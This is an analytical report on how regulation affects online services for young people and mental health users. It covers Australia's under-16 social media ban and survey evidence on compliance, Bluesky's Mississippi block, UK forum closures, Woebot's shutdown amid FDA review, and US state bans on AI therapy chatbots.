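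Some of the age checks were also weak. Some platforms invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, and some let a child repeat the same check until the result was 16 or over.

### How many under-16s left

Several groups of researchers asked young people or their parents about this in 2026. Besides the parent survey in its compliance report, eSafety worked with Stanford University's Social Media Lab on a study of children, published as eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). Barnes, Hall and colleagues' *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), from the University of Newcastle in Australia, appeared in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues' *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026) draws on a survey of teenagers by economists and psychologists from several countries. Xinhua's *Australian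 teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) summarises a smaller study in *JAMA Pediatrics* by researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, parents | 898 parents of children aged 8–15 | January–February 2026 | Children with an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3% |
| eSafety, children | 803 children aged 10–15 | Before the law and in March–April 2026 | Account holders fell from 52.4% to 42.1%; users fell from 85.9% to 81.5% |
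| Barnes and colleagues | 408 people aged 12–16 | Before the law and three months after | More than 85% of under-16s still used a covered platform |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | About 970 people aged 13–18, then 792 | March–April and June 2026 | 27% of those aged 14–15 complied in spring, and about 5–6% in June |
| James Cook and Deakin | 136 people aged 14–15 | July 2026 | 105 had kept or opened an account |

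The surveys all found that most young users stayed. Parents, whose answers are probably the least reliable, reported the biggest fall. Their survey included eight- and nine-year-olds, which explains some of the difference from the children's survey, but parents also seem to have become less aware of what their children were doing. Among children who said they had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% before the law to 33.3% after it.

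Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect using regression discontinuity, comparing people just under 16 with people just over 16, who should be alike in most other ways. They found no clear difference in daily use or time spent. But they had planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so the study could easily miss a smaller effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while rising from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which looks like an effect, though the comparison at the age limit did not confirm it. The researchers also recruited largely through advertisements and their own contacts, so the families may not have been typical.

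Compliance could have fallen between spring and June for social reasons. Teenagers told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would want two out of three of their peers to comply before they did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. If only a quarter comply, those who do have a reason to stop. However, according to Max Planck Society's *Social media*, only 423 of the 792 teenagers in the June survey had answered the earlier one, so some of the fall may come from the change in who took part.

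Children could easily keep their accounts. eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account why they had it, and let them give more than one reason. Half (50.2%) said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said that their account gave their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% said that a platform's check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location, and 10.9% had help from a parent. Parents were much more involved in getting children under 13 onto Facebook in 2011, perhaps because those children could then join only by giving a false birth date.

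### Where the others went

About 13 in every 100 children in the eSafety study had an account before the law but none three months after it. Ten of those 13 had still used a covered platform in the previous four weeks, either logged out or through somebody else's account. So most children who lost their accounts kept using the same services, such as TikTok or YouTube, with fewer features. One child aged 10 to 12 wrote that they could view only as a guest, "which is limited".

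There are some signs of movement to other services:

- The share of children using Pinterest, an image-sharing site that eSafety had not listed as covered, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. BeReal, a photo-sharing app, went from 0.2% to 2.2%.
- The share using a messaging service at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%.
- Daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29.0%.
- Children used AI chatbots, assistants and companions about as often as before.

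The evidence doesn't establish that the first three changes are displacement or that the fourth is good news about chatbots. Reddit use also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, although Reddit is one of the ten platforms the law covers. The increase in messaging appeared only among girls, who were using social media as often as before, so messaging had not replaced it. The eSafety study also had no comparison group, and its first survey took place around the end of the school year while the second fell in term time. According to the study, the changes may be ordinary fluctuation.

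The chatbot result is a weak test because few children had actually lost access to social media, so few needed a replacement. A fairer test would compare children who lost their accounts with children who kept them, and eSafety plans to do this once it has larger samples.

Other surveys list slightly different destinations. Pureprofile, a commercial data company, reported children moving to YouTube Kids and the chat service Discord, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). In the eSafety study, use of YouTube Kids barely changed, from 28.3% to 29.1%. Many parents would presumably be pleased if more children were moving there.

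### When moving elsewhere is a good result

Supporters of the law would say that if a service harms children, the aim is to have fewer of them on it, and their leaving counts against the law only if they end up somewhere worse. A 13-year-old who swaps an evening of TikTok for a group chat with school friends may well be better off.

The case for harm rests partly on a government-commissioned study. It found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, and that about 70% of these users had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour, according to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, also wants to give children a "reprieve from powerful and persuasive design features", according to eSafety's *Australia makes history with the social media minimum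 age* (2025). iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compares the law with minimum drinking ages. Many teenagers break those too, but few people would abolish them for that reason.

The comparison has some merit, because a drinking age works partly by changing what parents and teenagers regard as normal, and beliefs about social media have begun to change. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. By Bursztyn and colleagues' reasoning, such beliefs matter a great deal, because teenagers look to their peers before they comply. But compliance was lower in June than in spring, so the change in beliefs had not yet led to greater compliance. Inman Grant said in August that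 the law aims at long-term cultural change, according to MLex (2026).

Supporters have a weaker case on the size of the benefit. Reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health, as Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*. The benefit also depends on how a child gets round the law. Logging out removes some of the features that worry the regulator, such as a feed based on the child's own history, but giving a false adult age removes only the protections that platforms attach to teenagers' accounts.

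The only results so far on how the children are doing come from the law's first three months. The eSafety study found no change in sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress. When children were asked how the law had affected them, 65.4% said it had had no effect, 19.9% described a bad effect and 11.5% a good one. Before it started, 43.8% had expected a bad effect. These figures are little evidence of whether keeping children off social media helps or harms them, since most of the children were still using it.

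Better data should follow. eSafety scheduled further surveys for the middle and end of 2026 and for late 2027, and it will also use smartphone tracking and administrative records, which don't depend on what children report. Barnes and colleagues planned a follow-up for December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* is another group's protocol for a study with four rounds of data. The government must review the law by December 2027.

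Enforcement may change what these studies find. Stanciuc's *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (2026) describes a bill the government proposed in June to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. In October the communications minister announced court action against Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). In November the High Court heard two challenges to the law, one from Reddit. If the platforms start checking ages properly, children will for the first time have a strong reason to go elsewhere.

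### Bluesky in Mississippi

Mississippi's law lets minors use social media but requires services to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor can have an account, and limit minors' exposure to harmful material. It exempts sites that mainly offer news, sport, commerce or online games, according to MediaPost's *Bluesky Blocks Mississippi Users*.

On 22 August 2025, after the US Supreme Court declined to suspend Mississippi's law, Bluesky blocked everyone in the state. The company objected to collecting sensitive personal information from every user and tracking which users were children. It also told users that, as a small team, it could not justify building "the expensive infrastructure this requirement demands" while legal challenges were pending. *Bluesky Is Back for Mississippi Adults*, in the Mississippi Free Press, quotes the message and dates the end of the block to 8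 December.

Mississippi Today's *Bluesky social media app restores access for adult Mississippians* (2025) reports that Bluesky changed its age-checking system and then restored service in Mississippi only to adults, applying a policy it also used in Australia. Australian law forbade accounts for under-16s, but in Mississippi Bluesky could have admitted minors whose parents agreed, and it chose not to. The Mississippi decision is an exit of the kind the claim describes, and the people who lost the service were the ones the law was meant to protect.

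According to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*, Dreamwidth, an online journal service, also said it would temporarily block Mississippi, and Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network, stopped under-18s there from opening accounts. This let Nextdoor avoid asking parents for permission, as other services had done by banning under-13s.

While Bluesky was still blocking Mississippi, it agreed to verify ages in South Dakota and Wyoming, according to EFF (2025), a digital rights group that opposes such laws. Age checks alone therefore don't explain its decision. The details of Mississippi's law and the time a small company had to prepare seem to have made the difference. Larger platforms stayed in the state, and when Bluesky reopened there to adults, they still hadn't introduced the checks the law required. Teenagers who lost Bluesky could move to one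 of these networks, although nobody has measured how many did. Bluesky was a general service that had not been built for minors, so they lost one of several such options.

### Small forums in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to almost any service where users can see each other's posts, whatever its size. Operators must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to visit, the risks to them. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine an operator up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

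In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran a hosting service called Microcosm, announced that its roughly 300 small forums would close on 16 March 2025, the day before the first duties took effect. The best known was LFGSS, a forum for London cyclists. Kitchen objected mainly to the personal liability, which seemed disproportionate for someone running hobby forums on donations. LFGSS appears to have survived because other people took over running it. Some small sites based abroad blocked British visitors instead of closing.

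Kitchen's decision was voluntary, like Bluesky's, and the burden clearly prompted it. But a cycling forum is not a specialised tool for high-need users, and the duties that took effect in March 2025 dealt with illegal content in general. The case is more like that of the small catheter maker in Europe, where rules that applied to everyone were hardest on a small company. When a forum closes, its members can still use the large platforms.

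## Woebot and federal review of therapy software

Woebot, a specialised American chatbot for people with low mood and anxiety, fits the claim about asymmetric scrutiny much better than Bluesky or a cycling forum does. When it closed in 2025, its founder blamed the cost of federal review, and free general chatbots were available as replacements. But the company's trial records and sales material show that it had been scaling back for about two years before that, and FDA review explains only part of this.

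### A chatbot with a script

Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, founded the company behind Woebot in 2017 and launched the program on Facebook Messenger that year. Woebot drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that make them feel worse. It asked users how they were feeling and then led them through a short exercise. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes how the software interpreted what a user typed and followed a decision tree to the next reply, which the company had written in advance. An opening message told users that the program was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person.

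The script limited both what could go wrong and what the program could talk about. If the software detected worrying language, it offered a list of crisis lines. Nobody at the company read such messages as they came in, and Woebot Health warned in *Woebot, your behavioral health copilot* (2024), a booklet for health plans, that the app was not a suicide prevention service. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT writes each reply itself, so it can discuss almost anything, but nobody can check its replies beforehand.

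Investors put $8 million into Woebot in 2018 and $90 million in 2021, according to *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) by HLTH, a company that runs health industry events. Refractor's *Therapy shock* gives the total as $123 million. The company made a version for teenagers, with material on bullying and body image, and in 2023 it signed a three-year agreement with Akron Children's, a group of paediatric clinics and hospitals in Ohio. Clinicians in three underserved rural communities recommended Woebot to patients aged 13 to 17 who showed signs of depression or anxiety at their yearly check-ups.

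In 2021 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to WB001, Woebot's eight-week programme for postpartum depression. The designation is for devices that may treat a serious condition better than existing options. It gives the company more contact with the agency and priority review, but the company still has to prove that the device works.

### What the trials found

Woebot Health ran more research than most makers of wellness apps. The Digital Medicine Society's case study *Making behavioral health radically accessible* reports 16 clinical trials with more than 1,800 participants, an average of only about 110 per trial.

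The first and best known study of Woebot, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in 2017, recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. Half used Woebot for two weeks and the others received an e-book about depression. On a 27-point depression questionnaire, the Woebot group ended at 11.1 and the e-book group at 13.7. The groups did not differ on anxiety. Everyone knew which product they had, and 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group.

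A later four-week trial compared Woebot with clinician-led group CBT, a much harder test. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of chatbots for young people, reports that Woebot did no worse. It adds that the trial gave no effect size or significance test, so the result is weaker than it sounds.

Two trials of the kind that could have supported an application to the FDA ended early. BioWorld called the WB001 trial "pivotal", meaning that the company intended it as the main evidence for authorisation. trials.co's *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*, a copy of the public registry record, shows that it began in November 2022 at eight sites and stopped on 10 May 2023 with seven participants. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Digital Therapeutic vs Educational App for Depression Among Adolescents* shows that the company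 ended a trial in teenagers after six participants.

The largest postpartum trial appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the app closed. In *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned either the app or a waiting list to 267 people who had recently given birth.

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | 70 students, two weeks | E-book | Less depression (d = 0.44), no difference in anxiety |
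| WB001 | 7 women with postpartum depression | Educational app | Stopped early |
| Adolescent depression | 6 people aged 13–17 | Educational app | Stopped early |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 267, of whom 97 had symptoms of depression, eight weeks | Waiting list | Slightly less depression among the 97 (d = 0.16), less stress overall |

The statistic d measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.44 means the average Woebot user did better than about 67% of the comparison group, and a d of 0.16 means about 56%. If there were no difference, it would be 50%. Ajayi and colleagues had planned for 450 participants, but the sponsor ended recruitment early, partly to get results sooner. They acknowledge that the trial was too small to test whether the app worked.

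Smaller effects are more expensive to prove because they require larger trials. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 160 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.44, and about 1,200 for an effect of 0.16. The WB001 trial also used an educational app as its control, which is probably harder to beat than a waiting list. If the true benefit for new mothers was near 0.16, proving it to a regulator would have been very expensive, as much because of the product's modest effect as because of the FDA's rules.

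### How one sentence changes the rules

Therapy software falls under the same declared-purpose rule as the reading tutor. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) uses the term "digital mental health medical devices" for products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including those that improve access to mental health professionals.

If a company advertises that ten minutes a day with its chatbot treats depression, the software is a device, and the company normally needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it. For a new kind of treatment, that means clinical trials. The same software usually falls under the wellness policy and needs no review if the company says only that it helps users handle everyday stress. A company that sells a general chatbot and makes no health claim usually has no device to submit, even if thousands of its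 users ask about their depression every night.

Woebot Health developed software both as medical treatment and as general wellness support. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reproduced a description of WB001 as a prescription-only treatment to reduce symptoms of depression. CEBC's *Woebot for Adolescents*, an entry in a directory of child welfare programmes, lists the teenage version as a general wellness or support tool that the FDA had not evaluated. The company's booklet offered that version for "sadness and low mood", loneliness, grief and anxious mood. The trial that stopped after six teenagers had tested a closely related app as a device for depression.

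The company did this openly. DiMe's case study describes a plan for products "from general wellness to FDA-cleared". The plan was reasonable because the wellness version could reach people and bring in money while the company gathered evidence for the other. But the Ohio clinicians were recommending the wellness version to teenagers with signs of depression, so it was already reaching patients with the condition the company had left off its label. Similarly, with children's medicines, a company could earn money from a use it had never had to prove.

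### Why Woebot closed

The company announced the closure in April 2025 without giving a public reason. In July, after the app had shut down, Darcy told the health news site STAT that she blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). These had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, which composes its own replies. The company then faced a second obstacle, because the FDA had not told developers how to test products built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

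Her account deserves some weight because Woebot Health was unusually well prepared for regulators. It had a certified quality system and a breakthrough designation. According to *Woebot*, a student's analysis from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, the company boasted of having former FDA employees on its compliance team. If Woebot Health found authorisation too hard, a small start-up would probably do worse.

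However, the app that closed did not need the FDA's authorisation. Woebot Health had offered versions of it for eight years without authorisation, and the agency did not order it to stop. Although the cost of review can explain why the company never had a prescription product, it can't by itself explain why the company also gave up the unreviewed app. That app must have earned too little to be worth keeping or had poor prospects.

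The timing also points to other causes. In early 2023 the company withdrew the app from people supported by GroceryAid, a British charity for grocery workers. GroceryAid's *Woebot Update* attributes this to a change in business focus. Anyone could once start a free trial and then pay for a subscription. By April 2024, according to Woebot Health's *Working on yourself, made easier*, new users had to be in a study or have an access code from an employer, clinic or other partner. The company said people had the best experience when a healthcare provider supervised the product. It reported 1.5 million users in September 2023 and the same round figure in October 2024. So the general public could no longer sign up for Woebot more than a year before the closure, because the company had chosen to sell to health plans and employers.

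That choice made the company dependent on organisations that were cautious about paying. FDA clearance does not guarantee a mental health app an income either. *A prominent digital health company changes sales model* (Aguilar, 2023) reports that Akili, which makes a video game that the FDA cleared for children with ADHD, gave up selling it by prescription in September 2023 and announced that it would lay off 40% of its staff. Talkspace, an online therapy company, has since launched an AI guide for $19.99 a month. In an article from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the company's Jon Cohen says insurers are likely to "wait and see what the results are" before they pay for it. This evidence does not come from Woebot's own accounts, but it suggests that authorisation would have brought Woebot less money than it once hoped.

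The effect of free rivals is harder to assess. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, six months before the WB001 trial stopped, and could hold open conversations that Woebot's script couldn't. Woebot Health evidently felt the pressure, and in July 2023 it announced research on language models. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, describes the company's exploratory trial of a generative version. But no published figures show users leaving Woebot for ChatGPT, and the company's decision to close the app to the public would have cut user numbers anyway.

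The record for the WB001 trial gives only "Internal company decision" as the reason for stopping, which fits a shortage of money or participants as well as it fits Darcy's explanation. The trial required women to visit a clinic in person, and eight sites enrolled only seven women in six months. Ajayi and colleagues recruited through a phone app over roughly the following year, and 296 people gave their consent. Women were willing to try the product, so the way the company ran the pivotal trial may have been part of the problem. State bans on AI therapy can be ruled out as a cause, since the Illinois ban came after Woebot had closed. The maker of another app, Ash, complained about that ban in a message to its users, quoted in Fortune (2025).

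My own weighing would go wrong if it treated these causes as rivals, because free chatbots and FDA review worked together.

OpenAI kept improving ChatGPT without asking the FDA because it didn't offer the product as a treatment. Woebot Health wanted to sell treatments, so it faced trials, for which there was no agreed method, before it could match what users were getting elsewhere for free. This difference probably mattered most when Woebot Health tried to modernise its product. But federal law wouldn't have stopped the company from keeping its scripted app if the app had made a profit.

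Darcy kept nine people to work on a new product, and Aguilar writes that this time they would avoid the FDA. Stricter review thus led the company to pursue a product outside that review.

Nobody has published evidence on where Woebot's users went. The company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July 2025, so it is unlikely that anyone will trace them from its records. The Ohio teenagers still had the clinicians who had recommended the app, so some of them may have lost a supplement to their care and not replaced it.

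Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, launched the therapy app Yara AI in 2024 and shut it down the next year, for a different reason than Woebot's founder. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* that Braidwood decided the app was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. Someone counting specialised tools would record both Woebot and Yara as losses, but if Braidwood was right, users were better off without Yara.

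### A schizophrenia app that passed review

The FDA does clear some specialised therapy software. On 30 July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and social withdrawal. The date comes from *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from the app maker Veisund. Patients with schizophrenia are clearly high-need users, and BioWorld describes the condition as among the hardest in mental health to treat.

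Motivista, developed as CT-155, had the same breakthrough designation as WB001, but its developers were in a stronger position. Click Therapeutics, a specialist in prescription software, worked with Boehringer Ingelheim, a large German drug company that is used to paying for trials and already sells to doctors. The app is also meant to be used alongside medication, and it isn't a conversational AI, so the FDA did not have to work out how to test a program that writes its own replies.

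Motivista's clearance shows that products for very ill people can meet the FDA's standard, at least when a rich partner pays and the technology is familiar. A single clearance doesn't show that most developers can afford review. Akili's game also passed, and the company still couldn't build a business on prescriptions, so it is too early to count Motivista as a success for patients.

### The FDA and generative therapy products

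Moen checked the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on 29 September 2026 and found 1,614 authorisations, none for a generative product for a mental health condition. Veisund has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the list. Golshani and Joseph counted 1,430 authorisations at the end of 2025, so the FDA was adding AI devices quickly in other fields.

No product has been authorised, even though research exists. Fortune reports that a Dartmouth College team published the first known randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot in March 2025, but developers had no agreed view of how much evidence would be enough.

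The FDA consulted outside advisers about generative AI therapy chatbots on 6 November 2025. Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) explains that the committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. Its members gave advice on the evidence a maker should produce before sale, monitoring afterwards, labelling and how the product should fit into a patient's other care. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, so the chatbots that people were already using for support were largely outside the committee's remit.

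There was a legal reason for this, as the committee advises on medical devices. *Paranoid Android*, a bulletin from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, highlights one question from the meeting, which is whether a chatbot for coaching or emotional support is a device. Moen found no FDA guidance on mental health chatbots, and no second meeting, in the ten months that followed.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper has 26 questions for the public, proposes no policy changes and leaves open whether its ideas fit within the agency's existing powers.

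The paper's main idea is to judge risk on two scales. Covington (2026) describes the first as what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and the second as the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Risk rises along both. This table uses invented examples to show where different functions of a therapy product might fall.

| What the software does | A mistake would do little harm | A mistake could do serious harm |
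|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Explains what CBT is | Scores a patient's risk of suicide |
| Directs the user's action | Suggests a breathing exercise | Advises changing the dose of an antidepressant |
| Acts under supervision | Drafts a reminder for a nurse to send | Drafts a prescription for a doctor to sign |
| Acts alone | Books a routine appointment | Prescribes an antidepressant |

Woebot's script would have been easy to place in such a table because its staff knew every reply it could give. A generative chatbot may explain CBT in one message and, if the user asks, discuss antidepressant doses in the next. Its maker would have to prove that the product stays in the upper left of the table or accept the stricter review that applies to the lower right.

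Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also reports that functions patients use directly may need tighter controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise an error. This is a sound reason for caution, but it would put a chatbot for depressed patients under heavier review than a tool that gives the same advice to their psychiatrist.

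The two scales measure what software can do and how much harm it might cause. A general chatbot could score high on both, but the scales apply only to devices, so the scheme would make review of specialised tools more proportionate without extending it to general chatbots.

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would reduce the cost Darcy complained about. But people with depression often get worse without any app, and users who get worse may stop opening it. Without a comparison group, a company monitoring its own users could miss real harm or blame the app for a relapse that would have happened anyway.

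Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and device companies by the October deadline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that a badly calibrated scheme could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It also asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition. The Chamber's members include both device makers and companies that make general models, and this request would protect the model companies from the review that device makers face.

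People who doubt that these products are ready argue for stricter control. Braidwood made the strongest case by closing Yara, his own company. His argument applies at least as much to general chatbots that people use as therapists, which the discussion paper would not cover.

The FDA may already be moving towards lighter review. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a second-hand account on a health technology site, reported on 3 September that a pilot programme would let generative AI devices reach patients first and prove their safety later. If therapy chatbots qualify, a company in Woebot's position could sell a generative treatment while gathering that evidence, though it would still have to find someone to pay for the treatment.

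## State bans on AI therapy and the chatbots they leave out

Illinois banned AI therapy on 1 August 2025. The state used its licensing laws, which govern who may work as a therapist, so the FDA's lenient policy on wellness products does not protect companies there. Within a week, a specialised app called Ash was turning away new users in the state. Of the AI cases, this one best fits the claim about asymmetric scrutiny.

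### What Illinois forbids

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, explicitly including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy".

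Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and finding referrals, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. If they record or transcribe a session and use AI on it, the client must first agree in writing. A therapist may not let AI do any of the following:

- make therapeutic decisions on its own
- communicate with clients therapeutically
- produce a treatment plan that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved
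- detect emotions or mental states

An Illinois psychologist would probably break the law by setting up a chatbot to coach patients between sessions, even if the psychologist supervised it closely, although the same patients can talk to ChatGPT at home.

After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. The maker of a service with 1,000 users could face a fine of up to $10,000 if the department treated the whole service as one violation, or up to $10 million if it counted each user separately.

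### Whether the act covers ChatGPT

No clause mentions general chatbots, so whether the act covers them depends on how a court would read its definitions. One argument for covering them is that the act lists "provide" separately from "advertise", so a company could break the law by giving people therapy without promoting it. The act also defines therapeutic communication broadly enough to include reassurance and empathy for someone in distress, which ChatGPT offers to anyone who asks.

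But that broad definition applies only to what licensed professionals may let AI do, and only in clinical or professional settings. The ban on companies uses the narrower idea of services provided *to* treat or improve mental health, and OpenAI provides ChatGPT to answer questions about almost anything. The self-help exemption depends on what the maker claims to offer. This second reading seems stronger. Sara Gerke, a University of Illinois law scholar, takes a similar view in the Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, saying patients can still turn to tools like ChatGPT for therapy-like conversations.

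The department has not settled the matter. Its head, Mario Treto Jr., declined to discuss specific examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law", according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. In the department's announcement, he contrasted qualified professionals with "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet". That description fits ChatGPT better than an app trained for therapy, but the law's wording makes the app easier to act against.

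### Other states

Utah and Nevada had acted earlier in 2025, and five more states followed in 2026. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives the dates for those five, and *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) gives the details for Nevada, Utah and Tennessee.

| State | In force | What the law restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | No ban. Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their makers may not sell users' data |
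| Nevada | July 2025 | Claims that an AI is a therapist or doctor, and AI "specifically programmed" to give mental health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Mental health services that no professional provides, with exceptions for research |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Claims that an AI is a qualified mental health professional |
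| Maine | July 2026 | AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | August 2026 | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by licensed therapists |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 | Much the same as Illinois |

Moen and Becker's Behavioral Health disagree about when the Rhode Island law starts. Sources also differ on how many states have bans. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists every state in the table except Utah. That includes Tennessee, whose law restricts only what a company may claim, so a firm there could keep the same chatbot and change its advertisements.

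Nevada's wording excludes general chatbots even more clearly than Illinois's, because nobody has specifically programmed ChatGPT to give mental health care. Lopopolo (2026) explains in *U.S. states are all over the map* that Utah's lighter rules cover chatbots built for private, therapy-like conversations that a reasonable user would take for therapy. They must identify themselves as AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. A company that files a detailed safety policy with the state gains a defence against accusations of practising therapy without a licence. Makers of specialised tools therefore have a way to operate legally in Utah but not in Illinois.

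Vermont's ban is the most carefully drafted. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets companies offer AI therapy within a study that an ethics board has approved. It also lets professionals recommend software that the FDA has authorised. The FDA has authorised no generative product for a mental health condition, so for now an app like Ash could use only the research exception. The act defines mental health services as those given through therapeutic communications "and" therapeutic decisions, and it defines therapeutic decisions as final clinical judgments about diagnosis or treatment. Because the definition requires both, a court could conclude that the law doesn't cover a chatbot that comforts people but never makes such a judgment, even if its maker designed it for therapy. Unlike in Illinois, members of the public can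 sue, so courts may have to decide.

California nearly joined the list. According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the state's bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected in his veto message that the restrictions were too broad, for example in requiring a professional to approve routine screening results. His objection concerned clinics' use of AI, so it is unclear whether he would sign a narrower ban on therapy chatbots.

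### Ash leaves and Earkick changes its wording

Slingshot AI launched its free app Ash in July 2025 as the "first AI designed for therapy". *Slingshot AI Launches Ash* (Pennic, 2025) reports that the company had raised $93 million and spent 18 months on development and testing with 50,000 people. The Illinois ban took effect about a week after the launch.

Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) quotes a notice shown to people in Illinois who tried to set up a profile on Ash, which said the state was still working out its policies. By October, the app was urging Illinois users to email their legislators, according to Shastri's *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (2025). Its message blamed "misguided legislation" for shutting out apps like Ash and said the unregulated chatbots the law was aimed at could still do harm.

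This is a clear exit, because the company named the law as its reason, left at once, and had enough money to stay. But Earkick, whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda, stayed available in Illinois because its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, found the law "very muddy". Earkick had at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it after users wrote it in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025 it dropped therapy and medical terms again, and its "empathetic AI counselor" became a "chatbot for self care". Shastri describes a change to the website's wording but none to the software, so this looks like relabelling.

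The two companies responded differently to the same law, probably because of how they sold their products. Earkick could drop the word "therapy" and lose only some search traffic, but Slingshot had built its brand on the word. Slingshot's app, Ash, was also free, so leaving Illinois cost the company little income, while staying would have exposed it to fines of unknown size.

Ash entered the British market in July 2025 and withdrew in January 2026, according to conference slides from the Society for Digital Mental Health. The slides list withdrawal over "ambiguous guidance" among the burdens on purpose-built tools, and describe general chatbots as largely exempt, with no need for clinical validation. The society's members work on purpose-built tools and have an interest in lighter rules. But if uncertainty was enough to push Ash out of Britain, clear and lighter duties might keep more specialised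 tools on sale than silence from regulators would.

### The state's answer

Treto told Shastri that the goal was to make sure only licensed therapists did therapy. He said therapy needs empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". This is an incomplete answer to Ash, because ChatGPT isn't a licensed therapist either.

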